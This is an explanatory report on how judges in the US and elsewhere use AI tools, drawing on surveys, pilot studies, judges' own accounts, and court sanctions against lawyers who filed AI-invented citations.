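Judges can practice using AI even if their own courts don't offer it. In January 2025 the National Center for State Courts and Thomson Reuters opened an "AI sandbox" for judges and court staff. The center's *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025) describes it as a secure place to try the technology. Users sign in with a Microsoft account, type requests into an assistant based on ChatGPT, and can upload documents for it to summarize. A library of sample prompts helps beginners. The data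 stays in the center's own part of Microsoft's cloud, and users see a warning if they leave the sandbox for a commercial product, according to the center's *AI sandbox*. This addresses much of the worry about leaks, but the answers may still be inaccurate. The center doesn't describe any connection to a database of case law, and without one the assistant can invent a citation as easily as ChatGPT can.

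### Has anyone measured the time saved?

No study seems to have measured how much time AI saves in American state judges' chambers or how accurate it is there. The available evidence is mostly users' estimates. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Wu that AI instantly produces a case chronology that would take a law clerk between 30 minutes and an hour, but that comparison leaves out the time needed to check the chronology. Most accuracy tests of legal AI tools have taken place outside courts. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford University study in which LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then.

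The strongest evidence from working judges comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. In the first, 1,197 judges got a chatbot called JudgeGPT and training in using it for judicial work. Another 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course. JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes before it answers.

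Training greatly affected how much judges used the chatbot. Compared with the group without the chatbot, judges with the specific training logged in about 56 more times and sent 212 more prompts, while those with the general course logged in 10 more times and sent 25 more prompts. In a district with the median level of exposure, where about 20% of judges had both the tool and the specific training, courts closed an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases didn't rise.

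The result is encouraging, but the 6.3% is less certain than random assignment would normally make it. Pakistan's records count closed cases by district, so Mehmood and colleagues had to compare districts with more and fewer trained judges, using a single year of data after the training. The size of the effect is also hard to explain. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each must have closed nearly a third more cases, yet they sent about five prompts a week over the roughly 40 weeks of usage data. Perhaps those prompts saved a lot of work, or the judges taught their colleagues what they had learned, but some of the difference between districts may have had other causes.

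The study also measured cases closed, not hours. In surveys, the trained judges reported no clear change in the time they spent on legal research or administration, so they may have used the time saved to decide more cases. The appeal rate is a rough guide to accuracy, since a losing party may lack the money to appeal a wrong decision. It will take years to learn how often higher courts reverse these rulings. Pakistan's trial courts have few judges and weak research support. They are more like an American state court without clerks than a federal court, but the laws, the cases and the judges' previous experience with AI are different.

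A smaller project at the Superior Court of Québec, in Canada, tested accuracy more directly. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteer judges used nine specialized assistants built with Microsoft's Copilot for jobs such as editing, translating and finding the right article of a legal code. The court configured the assistants to refuse requests for draft judgments or summaries of long texts, so the project provides little evidence about the uses that Klapper promotes. In a survey after two months, 29% of the 17 judges who responded reported significant time savings and 47% reported moderate ones, according to the court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). Nobody timed the judges' work, and the court dropped its plan for a control group because supporting the participants took too much work.

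The project team also put ten test questions to each assistant. The translator averaged 9.8 out of 10. The criminal law assistant averaged 7.8, with scores from 3 to 9. It always quoted the expected text, but only half its answers were complete. The citation assistant got nine answers exactly right and invented an author's first name in the tenth. The team wrote the questions and graded the answers itself, and it acknowledged that judges ask harder questions. The Superior Court of Québec documented fewer than ten hallucinations across the tests and 893 sessions of use, but errors in everyday use were counted only if judges noticed and reported them.

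## How many federal judges use AI?

The best available estimate, from the Northwestern survey, is that about three in five active federal judges had used an AI tool in their work by December 2025, and about one in five used one at least weekly. The researchers picked judges at random, which makes their survey much better evidence than Campos's poll of her colleagues. But fewer than a quarter of the judges they picked replied, and the share of users is just under half based on answers to another question in the survey.

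### The survey and its results

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 1,738 active judges from public directories and court websites, since no definitive list exists. They left out the Supreme Court, the Court of International Trade and semi-retired senior judges. They then randomly selected about 29% of each type of judge, which gave the sample the same mix as the full list. The sample had 502 judges: 92 bankruptcy judges, 177 magistrate judges, 182 district judges and 51 appeals judges.

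The judges received an email announcing the survey on December 1, 2025, and the five-minute questionnaire a day later. The researchers sent three reminders before closing it on December 19. By then 112 judges (22.3%) had replied, including four who didn't fill out the form but emailed to say that they didn't use AI in their work. The team released its results on March 30, 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Federal Judges Are Split on AI Use* (2026), a notice from a law firm whose associate helped lead the project. One of the five authors is Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who praised AI-made chronologies and encourages other judges to try the technology. The Northwestern researchers kept the raw data and showed him only totals and anonymized answers.

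The main question listed 12 AI tools and asked how often the judge used each one at work. LawSites reported in *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) that six judges used at least one of the tools daily and 19 weekly. Another 22 used one monthly and 22 rarely. In total, 69 judges, or 61.6%, used AI. The other 43, or 38.4%, answered "never" for every tool or had emailed to say they didn't use AI.

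*Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (Thomsen, 2026) reported that over 60% of federal judges had used an AI tool "at least once" in their work. The phrase is fair, but it groups judges who tried ChatGPT once with judges who start every research task with AI. Nearly a third of the 69 judges who had used AI said they used it "rarely". If using AI means using it at least once a month, the share falls to 42%, so Law360's headline, *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, overstates the result.

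Legal AI tools were more popular than general-purpose ones, especially among frequent users.

| Tool | Judges who used it at all (of 112) | Judges who used it daily or weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research | 43 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 32 | 5 |
| CoCounsel | 23 | 9 |
| Copilot | 17 | 3 |
| Gemini | 17 | 3 |
| Lexis+ AI or Protégé | 9 | 2 |
| Grok | 5 | 1 |
| Perplexity | 3 | 0 |
| Claude | 1 | 0 |
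| Vincent AI | 1 | 0 |

Nobody used the other two tools, Harvey and Legora. All six judges who used AI daily used Westlaw's AI research every day. Only one federal judge had used Claude at work, although some of Campos's colleagues in San Diego preferred it for checking child support.

Access probably explains part of this pattern. Judges have used Westlaw and Lexis for decades, and both now include AI. Other tools may be off limits. One respondent called the judiciary's supply of approved AI tools "basically nil", and another was still waiting for permission to use even the AI in Westlaw or Lexis. Some of the 43 who had never used AI may have had no approved tool.

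Of the 110 judges who answered the survey's question about tasks, 33 (30%) said they used AI for legal research and 17 (15.5%) for reviewing documents. More than half of those who named any task named only one. When Jaitley and colleagues combined document review with summaries, timelines and analysis of text or audio, the total was 31.8%, slightly ahead of research. They call research the top use "by far", but that depends on counting those other tasks separately.

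Drafting was much rarer. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and jury instructions, and three used it to edit them. Eight used it to draft letters, articles and other documents not filed in cases. Two judges said they used AI to "make decisions" and five to "inform decisions". The questionnaire didn't define either phrase, and none of the published comments describes a ruling that AI made. When only two judges out of 110 give an answer, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 6%, which would be roughly 100 judges nationwide.

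About 40% of the judges said that others in their chambers (the judge's own office, including law clerks) used AI for legal research. A judge who never uses AI may still sign an order that relies on a clerk's AI search. The researchers think judges are more likely to underestimate their staff's AI use than to overestimate it, and some respondents admitted that they didn't know what their clerks were doing.

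### Sampling error and types of judge

A different random draw would have given a slightly different percentage. Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at 9 points either way, at 95% confidence, for an answer that half of the judges gave. For the 61.6%, the same method gives

1.96 × √(0.616 × 0.384 ÷ 112) × √(1,626 ÷ 1,737) = 0.087,

or 8.7 points. The first square root measures how much the share would vary between random samples of 112 judges, and the factor of 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The last term shrinks the margin a little because the researchers heard from about 6% of all the judges on their list. The result is a range of about 53% to 70%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a majority.

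The margins are much wider for each type of judge.

| | Bankruptcy | Magistrate | District | All, including appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 31 of 92 | 32 of 177 | 43 of 182 | 112 of 502 |
| Used a listed tool at work | 65% | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Used one daily or weekly | 32% | 22% | 14% | 22% |
| Attended AI training from court administration | 37% | 40% | 17% | 29% |
| Formally prohibit AI in chambers | 7% | 27% | 26% | 20% |
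| Optimistic about AI in the judiciary | 40% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Concerned about it | 50% | 30% | 48% | 42% |

The researchers give margins of error of 14 to 17 percentage points for these three types of judge, so the gap between district and bankruptcy judges in overall use could easily be chance. The gap in weekly use looks stronger, but it rests on ten bankruptcy judges and six district judges and is close to the limit of what chance would produce.

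Only six of the 51 appeals judges replied, and the researchers treat their answers as anecdotal. Subtracting the other types of judge from the totals shows that all six had used a listed tool, two of them weekly. Excluding them lowers the share of users from 62% to 59.4% (63 of 106), just under the headline figure of "more than 60%". Weighting each type of judge by its true size instead raises the share to about 63%, because appeals judges make up 10% of the full list but only 5% of the replies. Neither change matters much given the margin of error.

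The article's limitations section swaps two response rates, giving 23.6% for magistrate judges and 18.1% for district judges. The article's table correctly gives 18.1% for magistrate judges (32 of 177) and 23.6% for district judges (43 of 182). The mistake doesn't affect any of the results.

### The 390 judges who didn't reply

The margin of error accounts only for chance variation in random sampling. It is reliable only if the 112 judges who replied are similar to the 390 who didn't. Linna said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that a random sample gives a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges, subject to the usual limits of surveys. That is true of the 502 judges the team chose, but those judges then decided for themselves whether to reply.

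If none of the 390 judges who did not reply used AI, the share of users would be 13.7% (69 of 502). If all of them did, it would be 91.4% (459 of 502). The replies alone can't narrow this range, but the true share is probably well inside it, because either extreme would require 390 judges in courts across the country to behave identically, while those who replied split 69 to 43 between users and non-users.

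Less extreme assumptions about the 390 judges who didn't reply still give very different answers. If they used AI at half the rate of those who did reply, the share for all 502 would be 38%. If 80% of them used it, the share would be 76%. About 47% of them would have to use AI for the overall share to reach half. That seems likely, but the survey can't confirm it.

The 61.6% figure could be too high or too low. Campos's poll has the same problem, since enthusiasts may have been more eager to reply and secret users less so. The emails from the four judges who didn't fill in the form suggest that some non-users thought the survey had little to do with them. Others like them may have deleted it, which would make the figure too high. It would be too low if the form's required email address put off judges who use AI without approval, despite the promise of confidentiality. Very busy judges may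 also have skipped the survey, and they would be especially likely to use AI if the panel was right that workload drives judges to it.

The replies can't show which effect is larger, because the researchers know almost nothing about the other 390 except which courts they sit on. The article doesn't report a common check, which is to compare people who answer at once with those who answer only after a reminder, on the theory that late repliers are more like people who never reply.

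### What counted as using AI

The choice of question affected the estimate almost as much as sampling error. When asked what they used AI for, 56 of 110 judges (51%) chose "I don't use AI in my work", leaving 54 (49%) as users. But 15 of those 56 had just reported using at least one of the listed tools: seven rarely, five monthly and three weekly.

Jaitley and colleagues suggest that the 15 overlooked something or used AI so seldom that they didn't think it counted. The second explanation fits the seven who chose "rarely" better than the three weekly users. Based on the comments, a third possibility is that judges differed on what counts as AI use. One respondent used ChatGPT to understand the technology but said they did not use it in their work. Another sometimes looked at the Gemini answer above Google's search results. A judge could reasonably call either of these AI use or not, and the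 survey, by design, did not define the term.

The same vagueness could also leave some AI use unreported. One judge asked whether text prediction counted. Another used no AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who did. Westlaw offers AI features alongside its ordinary search, so some judges may use them without thinking of them as AI.

Sixty-two percent of respondents had used a listed tool, and 49% named something they used AI for. The 49% figure is closer to the panel's topic, which was using AI to get through the day's cases.

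### Training, chambers rules and attitudes

Of the 108 judges who answered, about 45% said that court administrators had provided no AI training, and 16% weren't sure. Of the 42 who had been offered training, 31 took it. Demand seems reasonably strong, although judges interested enough to answer a survey about AI may also be more likely to attend a class on it.

A third of judges permitted AI in their chambers, including 7.4% who encouraged it. Another 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. Most of the remaining judges had no staff.

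These categories overlap in practice. One judge who "permitted and encouraged" AI banned it from generating orders, opinions or communications. A judge who "formally prohibited" it let clerks use Westlaw's AI for legal research, and one with "no official policy" allowed research with Westlaw or Lexis but no drafting. All three had much the same rule, which allowed AI for legal research but required people to write the rulings. Others were stricter, including one chambers that tried CoCounsel and then banned AI for research and decisions because the team thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

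Judges were almost evenly divided about AI's potential for the judiciary. According to Practice Source's *Lawsites Report*, 13% were very optimistic, 30.6% somewhat optimistic, 14.8% neutral, 27.8% somewhat concerned and 13.9% very concerned. Bankruptcy judges were more often concerned than optimistic, even though they had the highest rate of weekly use.

The written comments show how one judge can hold both views. Many respondents liked AI for finding a starting point in an unfamiliar area of law or locating testimony in a long transcript, but they also had specific reasons to distrust it. One described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI version were fake. The judge didn't know which tool the clerk had used, so it's unclear whether legal AI tools would have done better. Another judge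 had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. That account is secondhand, but if it's right, summarizing is less safe than many respondents assumed. One respondent had stopped exploring AI because other judges had recently issued opinions with AI errors in them, presumably the Wingate and Neals orders.

Several judges worried more about AI's effect on people than about its mistakes. One feared "atrophying judicial skills" if AI replaced legal research and analysis. Another, whose spouse teaches, noted that the undergraduates of 2025 will be the law clerks of 2030. A third argued that judges and clerks need regular practice in research and analysis to keep thinking critically, and that easy answers make them dependent. The survey can't test these claims because it measured use at a single point in time and didn't examine anyone's work.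 The concern helps explain why some judges would reject even a perfectly accurate tool, since they believe a judge comes to understand a case partly by doing the research.

### No question about workload

The questionnaire had no questions about caseloads, backlogs, working hours or the number of clerks, so the survey can't show whether judges with more cases use AI more. In the only published comment that includes a caseload, a judge with between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time was "somewhat concerned" about AI and doubted that chambers would catch invented citations unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out. It is unclear from the comment whether the judge used AI.

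The survey did find that judges who used AI more in their personal lives tended to use it more at work. Outside work, 38% of judges used AI daily or weekly, usually for travel plans, restaurant tips, household repairs and general questions. Jaitley and colleagues measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and got 0.355, a moderate association. Their test put the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance at about 4 in a million, but that figure is rough because they spread 108 judges over 25 combinations of answers, or about four judges per combination. The link is plausible, since someone who already uses AI at home will probably find it easier to use at work.

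Familiarity and workload could both matter. A researcher could compare them by matching judges' answers with the caseload statistics that federal courts publish, but this survey's confidentiality promise would make that difficult to do in public.

### What federal judges have said since

No later survey of federal judges seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (July 2026) still relied on the Northwestern figures. The Northwestern researchers plan to expand their study. The National Center for State Courts' interviews with 13 early adopters are no substitute for a later survey, though Law360 called that project a "survey".

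The current share is probably higher than it was in December 2025. Pemberton (2026) reports in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* that Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in San Diego, said at an event in fall 2026 that many more judges now wanted to learn to use AI. But Goddard trains judges in AI, so she meets the ones who are interested in it, and Pemberton wrote for Everlaw, which sells AI software to lawyers. Judges who want to learn to use AI also may not be using it yet.

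Individual judges' accounts show more clearly what regular use involves. The judges who speak publicly about AI are mostly enthusiasts, but even they set limits. Maritza Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado who helped found a consortium for judges interested in AI, uses it most often for presentations. Braswell (2026) explains in *Judges On AI* that she also uses it to prepare for hearings with technical witnesses. She tells the model to act as a particular kind of expert, gives it anonymized background and gets a primer that helps her ask better questions. She studies the issues herself before using AI and checks the law afterward. Her chambers do not use AI to evaluate evidence, draft opinions or recommend outcomes.

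Braswell considers AI riskiest in areas she knows little about, because she is less likely to notice an error. A primer on digital forensics would seem to carry that risk. At the hearing, the witness can correct a mistaken question, but only if the mistake comes up.

Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida who called himself "a little bit of a power user", has used AI to research a question that arose during a hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Like Campos's colleagues with their quick questions, he would have had little time to check the answer, although the lawyers could object immediately.

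Goddard's use of AI goes further than Braswell's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported that she used it even for initial drafts of orders. *Federal Judge Allison Goddard on AI Use by the Judiciary*, which describes her interview with Roberts, reports a narrower use, in which AI drafts limited portions, particularly neutral summaries of each side's arguments, and she interprets the law herself. She has also built collections of her past orders in Social Security cases, which often depend on detailed facts, so she can ask AI how she handled similar problems that a keyword search might miss. This use is sensible because she can recognize her own rulings and check them easily, but it could also lead her to repeat an old mistake.

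*Chambers Guidelines for Use of Generative AI* (Goddard, 2025) allows her staff to use only tools she has approved. They must tell her when they have used AI and be ready to explain how.

Some uses are harder to separate from the decision itself. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has consulted chatbots about the ordinary meaning of words, which can decide a dispute over a contract or statute. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told The Verge in *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) that treating ChatGPT or Claude as a reference tool for American English is a mistake because it ignores how developers train and tune the models to give a certain kind of answer. A chatbot's reply may reflect the developers' choices as well as how people speak.

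### A judge's test on a real trial

The most detailed account comes from Rodriguez (2025). *Judging AI* describes how he tested AI on a trial over Texas voting laws with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcripts. He uploaded the record to software from a company called Merlin and asked it to draft findings on one claim, that a limit on paid canvassing near mail-in ballots violated free speech. He ran the test only after publishing his own ruling, which he left out of the upload so that the software couldn't copy it.

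On the first attempt, the software, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 12 pages, of which only two or three were relevant. The draft discussed other parts of the law and even parties who had left the case. It applied strict scrutiny, the demanding legal test Rodriguez had also chosen, but he suspected it did so only because the plaintiffs, who favored that test, had filed more briefs. If he was right, a party could influence an AI draft by filing more briefs.

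For the second attempt, Rodriguez asked only for facts and specified the parties, the topics and the kind of testimony he wanted. The 10-page response included specific, accurate examples of groups that had canceled events or cut back their canvassing. He called the results impressive. But he had asked how the law "has limited" the plaintiffs' speech, which assumed a point the plaintiffs had to prove. That was fair because he had already ruled. A judge who hadn't yet decided would also need to ask for the evidence on the other side.

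This matters for Rodriguez's claim to Bloomberg Law that with AI a ruling could take two months instead of ten. The two months are an estimate, and he wrote the successful prompt after working through the whole case, so part of the ten months went into learning what to ask. The test still shows that AI can find testimony quickly in a huge record, and the models available now are far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even so, Rodriguez wrote that he did not use generative AI to draft orders he would file, and he warned that a judge might become "anchored" to the first answer. Alan Albright, another federal judge in western Texas, sees the benefit mainly in administrative work and organizing materials, which would leave judges more time for contested issues (Albright, in *Judges On AI*).

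AI can also add work. Willie Epps, a federal magistrate judge in Missouri, said at the Everlaw event that he now reviews his law clerks' drafts far more critically because they use AI, according to Pemberton. He wants to be sure that every citation is accurate before anything leaves his chambers. The clerks may well finish their drafts sooner, but his extra checking offsets some of the time they save.

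## What happens to lawyers who file citations that AI invented?

US courts have fined lawyers who filed AI-invented citations, removed them from cases, refused to pay them and suspended them, though many have received only a warning. Campos told the Stanford audience about a lawyer whose AI tool had attributed invented quotations to real cases. The case is *United States v. Farris*, which three judges of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided on April 3, 2026, less than two weeks before the panel. Saxena gave its name as "United States v. Johnson-Ferris". The defendant's full name, John C. Farris, sounds a lot like "Johnson Ferris" when spoken, so Campos probably had the right case and someone misheard her.

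### The Farris briefs

Farris pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug case. The trial judge found that he had played a leading role, which raises the sentence that federal guidelines recommend, and Farris appealed that finding. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, was paid from public funds.

Howe had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, the legal AI tool that some of Campos's colleagues use, and generate a first draft of the opening brief. He then spent six hours adding to the draft, and he prepared the reply brief the same way. The name of the file he submitted, "CoCounsel Skill Results", first made the judges suspicious.

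When the judges checked the brief, they found three quotations that weren't in the sources it cited. The sources were real: the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and two earlier Sixth Circuit rulings, *Washington* and *Anthony*. The judges couldn't find similar wording in any other relevant authority either, so a simple mix-up was unlikely.

Howe's briefs also misstated what the two rulings had decided. He wrote that the court in *Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld one. The court in *Anthony* did throw out an increase, but over a counting question that had nothing to do with Farris. In the invented quotation, the *Anthony* judges found no evidence that the defendant supervised anyone, but the real defendant had conceded that he did.

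The court ordered Howe to explain himself, and he admitted everything. He said he had never used CoCounsel for an appeal brief before and hadn't properly checked its work. The judges credited his candor and noted that he appeared to have no earlier misconduct of this kind. They still denied him any pay for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him to the court's chief judge for possible discipline. They also sent the opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association's disciplinary clerk, but they didn't fine him.

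Saxena's press account wrongly says that the court "vacated the result." To vacate a decision is to cancel it, but the Sixth Circuit judges wrote that they were not resolving Farris's appeal. They had the clerk lock Howe's briefs, appoint a new lawyer and set a new briefing schedule. Readers of Saxena's account could think that the AI errors had helped Farris, but his sentence stayed in place and he had to wait longer to find out whether it was too harsh.

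### Whiting and the range of penalties

Three weeks earlier, other judges of the same court had been much harsher in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, which grew out of a dispute over a 2022 fireworks show in Tennessee. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in briefs by two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. They fined each man $15,000 and ordered the pair to pay the other side's legal fees for three appeals, plus double its court costs, LawSites reported.

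The court never found that AI was to blame. It had asked Irion and Egli whether they used AI, but they refused to answer and argued that the order was void because no judge had signed it. The judges said it didn't matter where the citations came from, since a lawyer must read every case before citing it. They also held that asking who wrote a brief, and whether AI helped, doesn't violate the confidentiality between lawyer and client. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog expects this to encourage trial judges to ask the same questions.

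The number of errors accounts for part of the difference from *Farris*, and the lawyers' behavior for much of the rest. Howe answered the court's questions and accepted responsibility. Irion and Egli defied the court while appealing penalties for earlier misconduct, and both had been disciplined before for a lack of candor. In August 2025 a federal trial court had suspended Irion for five years for lying to it in the same litigation.

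Other rulings from around the same time fit this pattern. The details of *Fletcher*, *Lnu* and *Couvrette* below come from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

| Case | Court and date | Penalty | What affected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Farris* | Sixth Circuit, April 2026 | No pay, removal, disciplinary referral | Prompt admission |
| *Whiting* | Sixth Circuit, March 2026 | $15,000 each, opponents' fees, double costs, disciplinary referral | Defiance and earlier discipline |
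| *Fletcher v. Experian* | Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 | Lawyer was not forthcoming |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court | Lawyers corrected the errors without disclosing AI use |
| *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* | Federal trial court, North Carolina, May 2026 | Public reprimand | Lawyer concealed AI use but had already lost his job |
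| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Federal trial court, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 | Deletion of fake cases, which the judge called a coverup |

Judges rely on several sources of authority for these penalties. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, lawyers who sign a filing certify that existing law, or a reasonable argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. On appeal, Rule 38 lets judges award fees and up to double costs against a frivolous appeal. In *Whiting* the judges ruled that an appeal built on invented cases is frivolous "as argued", even if a better argument might have been available. Courts also have "inherent authority" to punish abuse of the judicial process without relying on a particular rule. The judges used this power to impose the $15,000 fines, and had to find bad faith to do so.

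Rule 11 can be a poor fit when a lawyer gets the law right but invents the support for it. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), government lawyer Rudy Renfer filed a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings, and the plaintiff spotted the errors. Renfer testified that he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. Judge Robert Numbers thought Renfer's legal arguments were valid, so he relied on the court's inherent authority instead of Rule 11. Renfer had first blamed a clerical error and mentioned AI only when Numbers questioned him under oath about each false passage. Numbers wrote that this would ordinarily justify a serious penalty, but he only reprimanded Renfer because the Justice Department had reportedly fired him the day after the hearing.

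Large payments are unusual. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in a public database of AI errors, and only 158, or 27%, recorded a payment of more than $1. The median payment was $3,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees. The Oregon Court of Appeals has set rates. In December 2025 it ordered a lawyer to pay $500 for each of two fabricated citations and $1,000 for a fabricated quotation, according to ComplexDiscovery. At those rates, Howe's three quotations would have cost $3,000.

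Courts were still imposing tough penalties in the fall of 2026. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). That award made the lawyer who caused the errors pay for the work of finding them, one of the options the panel's organizers had asked about.

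### Surden's thousand incidents

Saxena reported that Surden said federal courts had at least 1,000 recorded incidents of lawyers filing fabricated citations. The best public check on that figure is *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database Vaquill used. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, lists decisions there in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), the database had 2,203 cases on October 19, 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. But a copy saved nine days after the panel had only 1,352, and those came from courts around the world, not just US federal courts.

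The total in June was 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada and 74 from Australia, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 US cases as of the start of that month, about 720 federal and 340 state. About 40% involved lawyers, and the rest involved self-represented litigants.

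That makes about 420 cases involving lawyers in state and federal courts. If lawyers' share was the same in both systems, about 290 of those cases were federal, less than a third of the figure in Saxena's article. The database still didn't support the claim on October 12, when Vaquill had 587 entries for lawyers across all US courts and 885 for self-represented litigants.

The main legal publishers' counts were lower still. By June 5, Lexis had attached a warning about suspected AI citations to 673 federal decisions and Westlaw to 645, according to UNC Law Library. Both counts include cases in which the filer had no lawyer.

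Surden's number was therefore probably a total for all filers in all US courts. If the US share of the database was about 70% in April, as it was in June, there were roughly 940 US cases shortly after the panel. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) also counted more than 1,000 filings, but that total too included filings by people without lawyers. Either Surden or Saxena may have mistakenly narrowed the total to lawyers in federal courts. "Incidents" could also have meant individual false citations, but then 1,000 would be much too low, because a single brief can contain dozens.

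The number of US lawyers' entries in the database has risen steeply. Vaquill counted 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some of the increase may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. Some decisions are also added to the database late. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the worldwide total at 712 in December 2025, but by October 2026 the database had about 939 decisions from before 2026. A few of the extra 227 were probably from late December, but most must have been found later, so the 2026 figures will keep growing too.

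### Will specialized tools solve the problem?

Yew expected invented citations to become less common as AI tools became more specialized for legal practice. *Farris* complicates her prediction, since CoCounsel is a specialized tool from one of the largest legal publishers. But Howe's brief partly supports it, because the cases in question were real, as one would expect from a tool that searches a legal database.

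Misused real cases are already a large part of the problem. According to Demir, someone cited a real authority for a point it didn't support in 933 (42%) of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same fault in the AI features of Westlaw and Lexis. If a lawyer asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense, the AI might give a plausible answer and cite a case that doesn't support it.

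Court records make it hard to tell how often specialized tools are responsible. Only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries that Vaquill counted name a tool. About 57 of those name ChatGPT or one of its models, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers prepare with each kind of tool, so these numbers can't show which kind is safer.

Tests should be a better guide, but the best-known one is now mainly of historical interest. In the 2024 Stanford study, which Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) published as *Hallucination-Free*, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and Westlaw's AI research 42%. Westlaw also hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI. LawSites reported in 2024 that the researchers suspected this was partly because Westlaw's answers were longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis's 219, which gave it more chances to be wrong. Both tools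 did better than GPT-4, the leading general-purpose model at the time. The judges in *Farris* cited the study as a warning, but LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study didn't cover CoCounsel.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) found less difference between specialized and general tools. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 US legal research questions without knowing who or what had written them. Three legal AI tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT with web search. The legal tools scored 6 points higher for citing valid and relevant sources. Lawyers working without AI scored 69% overall, lower than any of the AI products, which scored 74% to 78%.

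These results favor AI in general more than they favor specialized tools. They also leave out all the market leaders, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vendors could withdraw before publication, which would tend to make the results look better if the weaker ones did so. Some participants were also Vals AI's customers.

Searching real sources helps AI systems but doesn't guarantee a sound answer. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems that search legal texts before answering, and tested them on European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil law. The best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 8% of its answers on civil law and 20% on data protection. The worst, which used a small open model, did so in 48% of its data protection answers.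 The paper's separate rates for answers that contradict the law are harder to trust, because the GPT-5 system's rate on civil law is 17%, about twice the 8% total that should include it.

Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents. About 25% of the citations from the earliest models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the citation, so they would have missed an invented quotation from a real case, as in *Farris*.

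Small error rates matter because briefs contain many citations. If a brief has 20 citations and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − (1 − 0.0123)^20, or 22%, at the lower rate and 74% at GPT-5.1's rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

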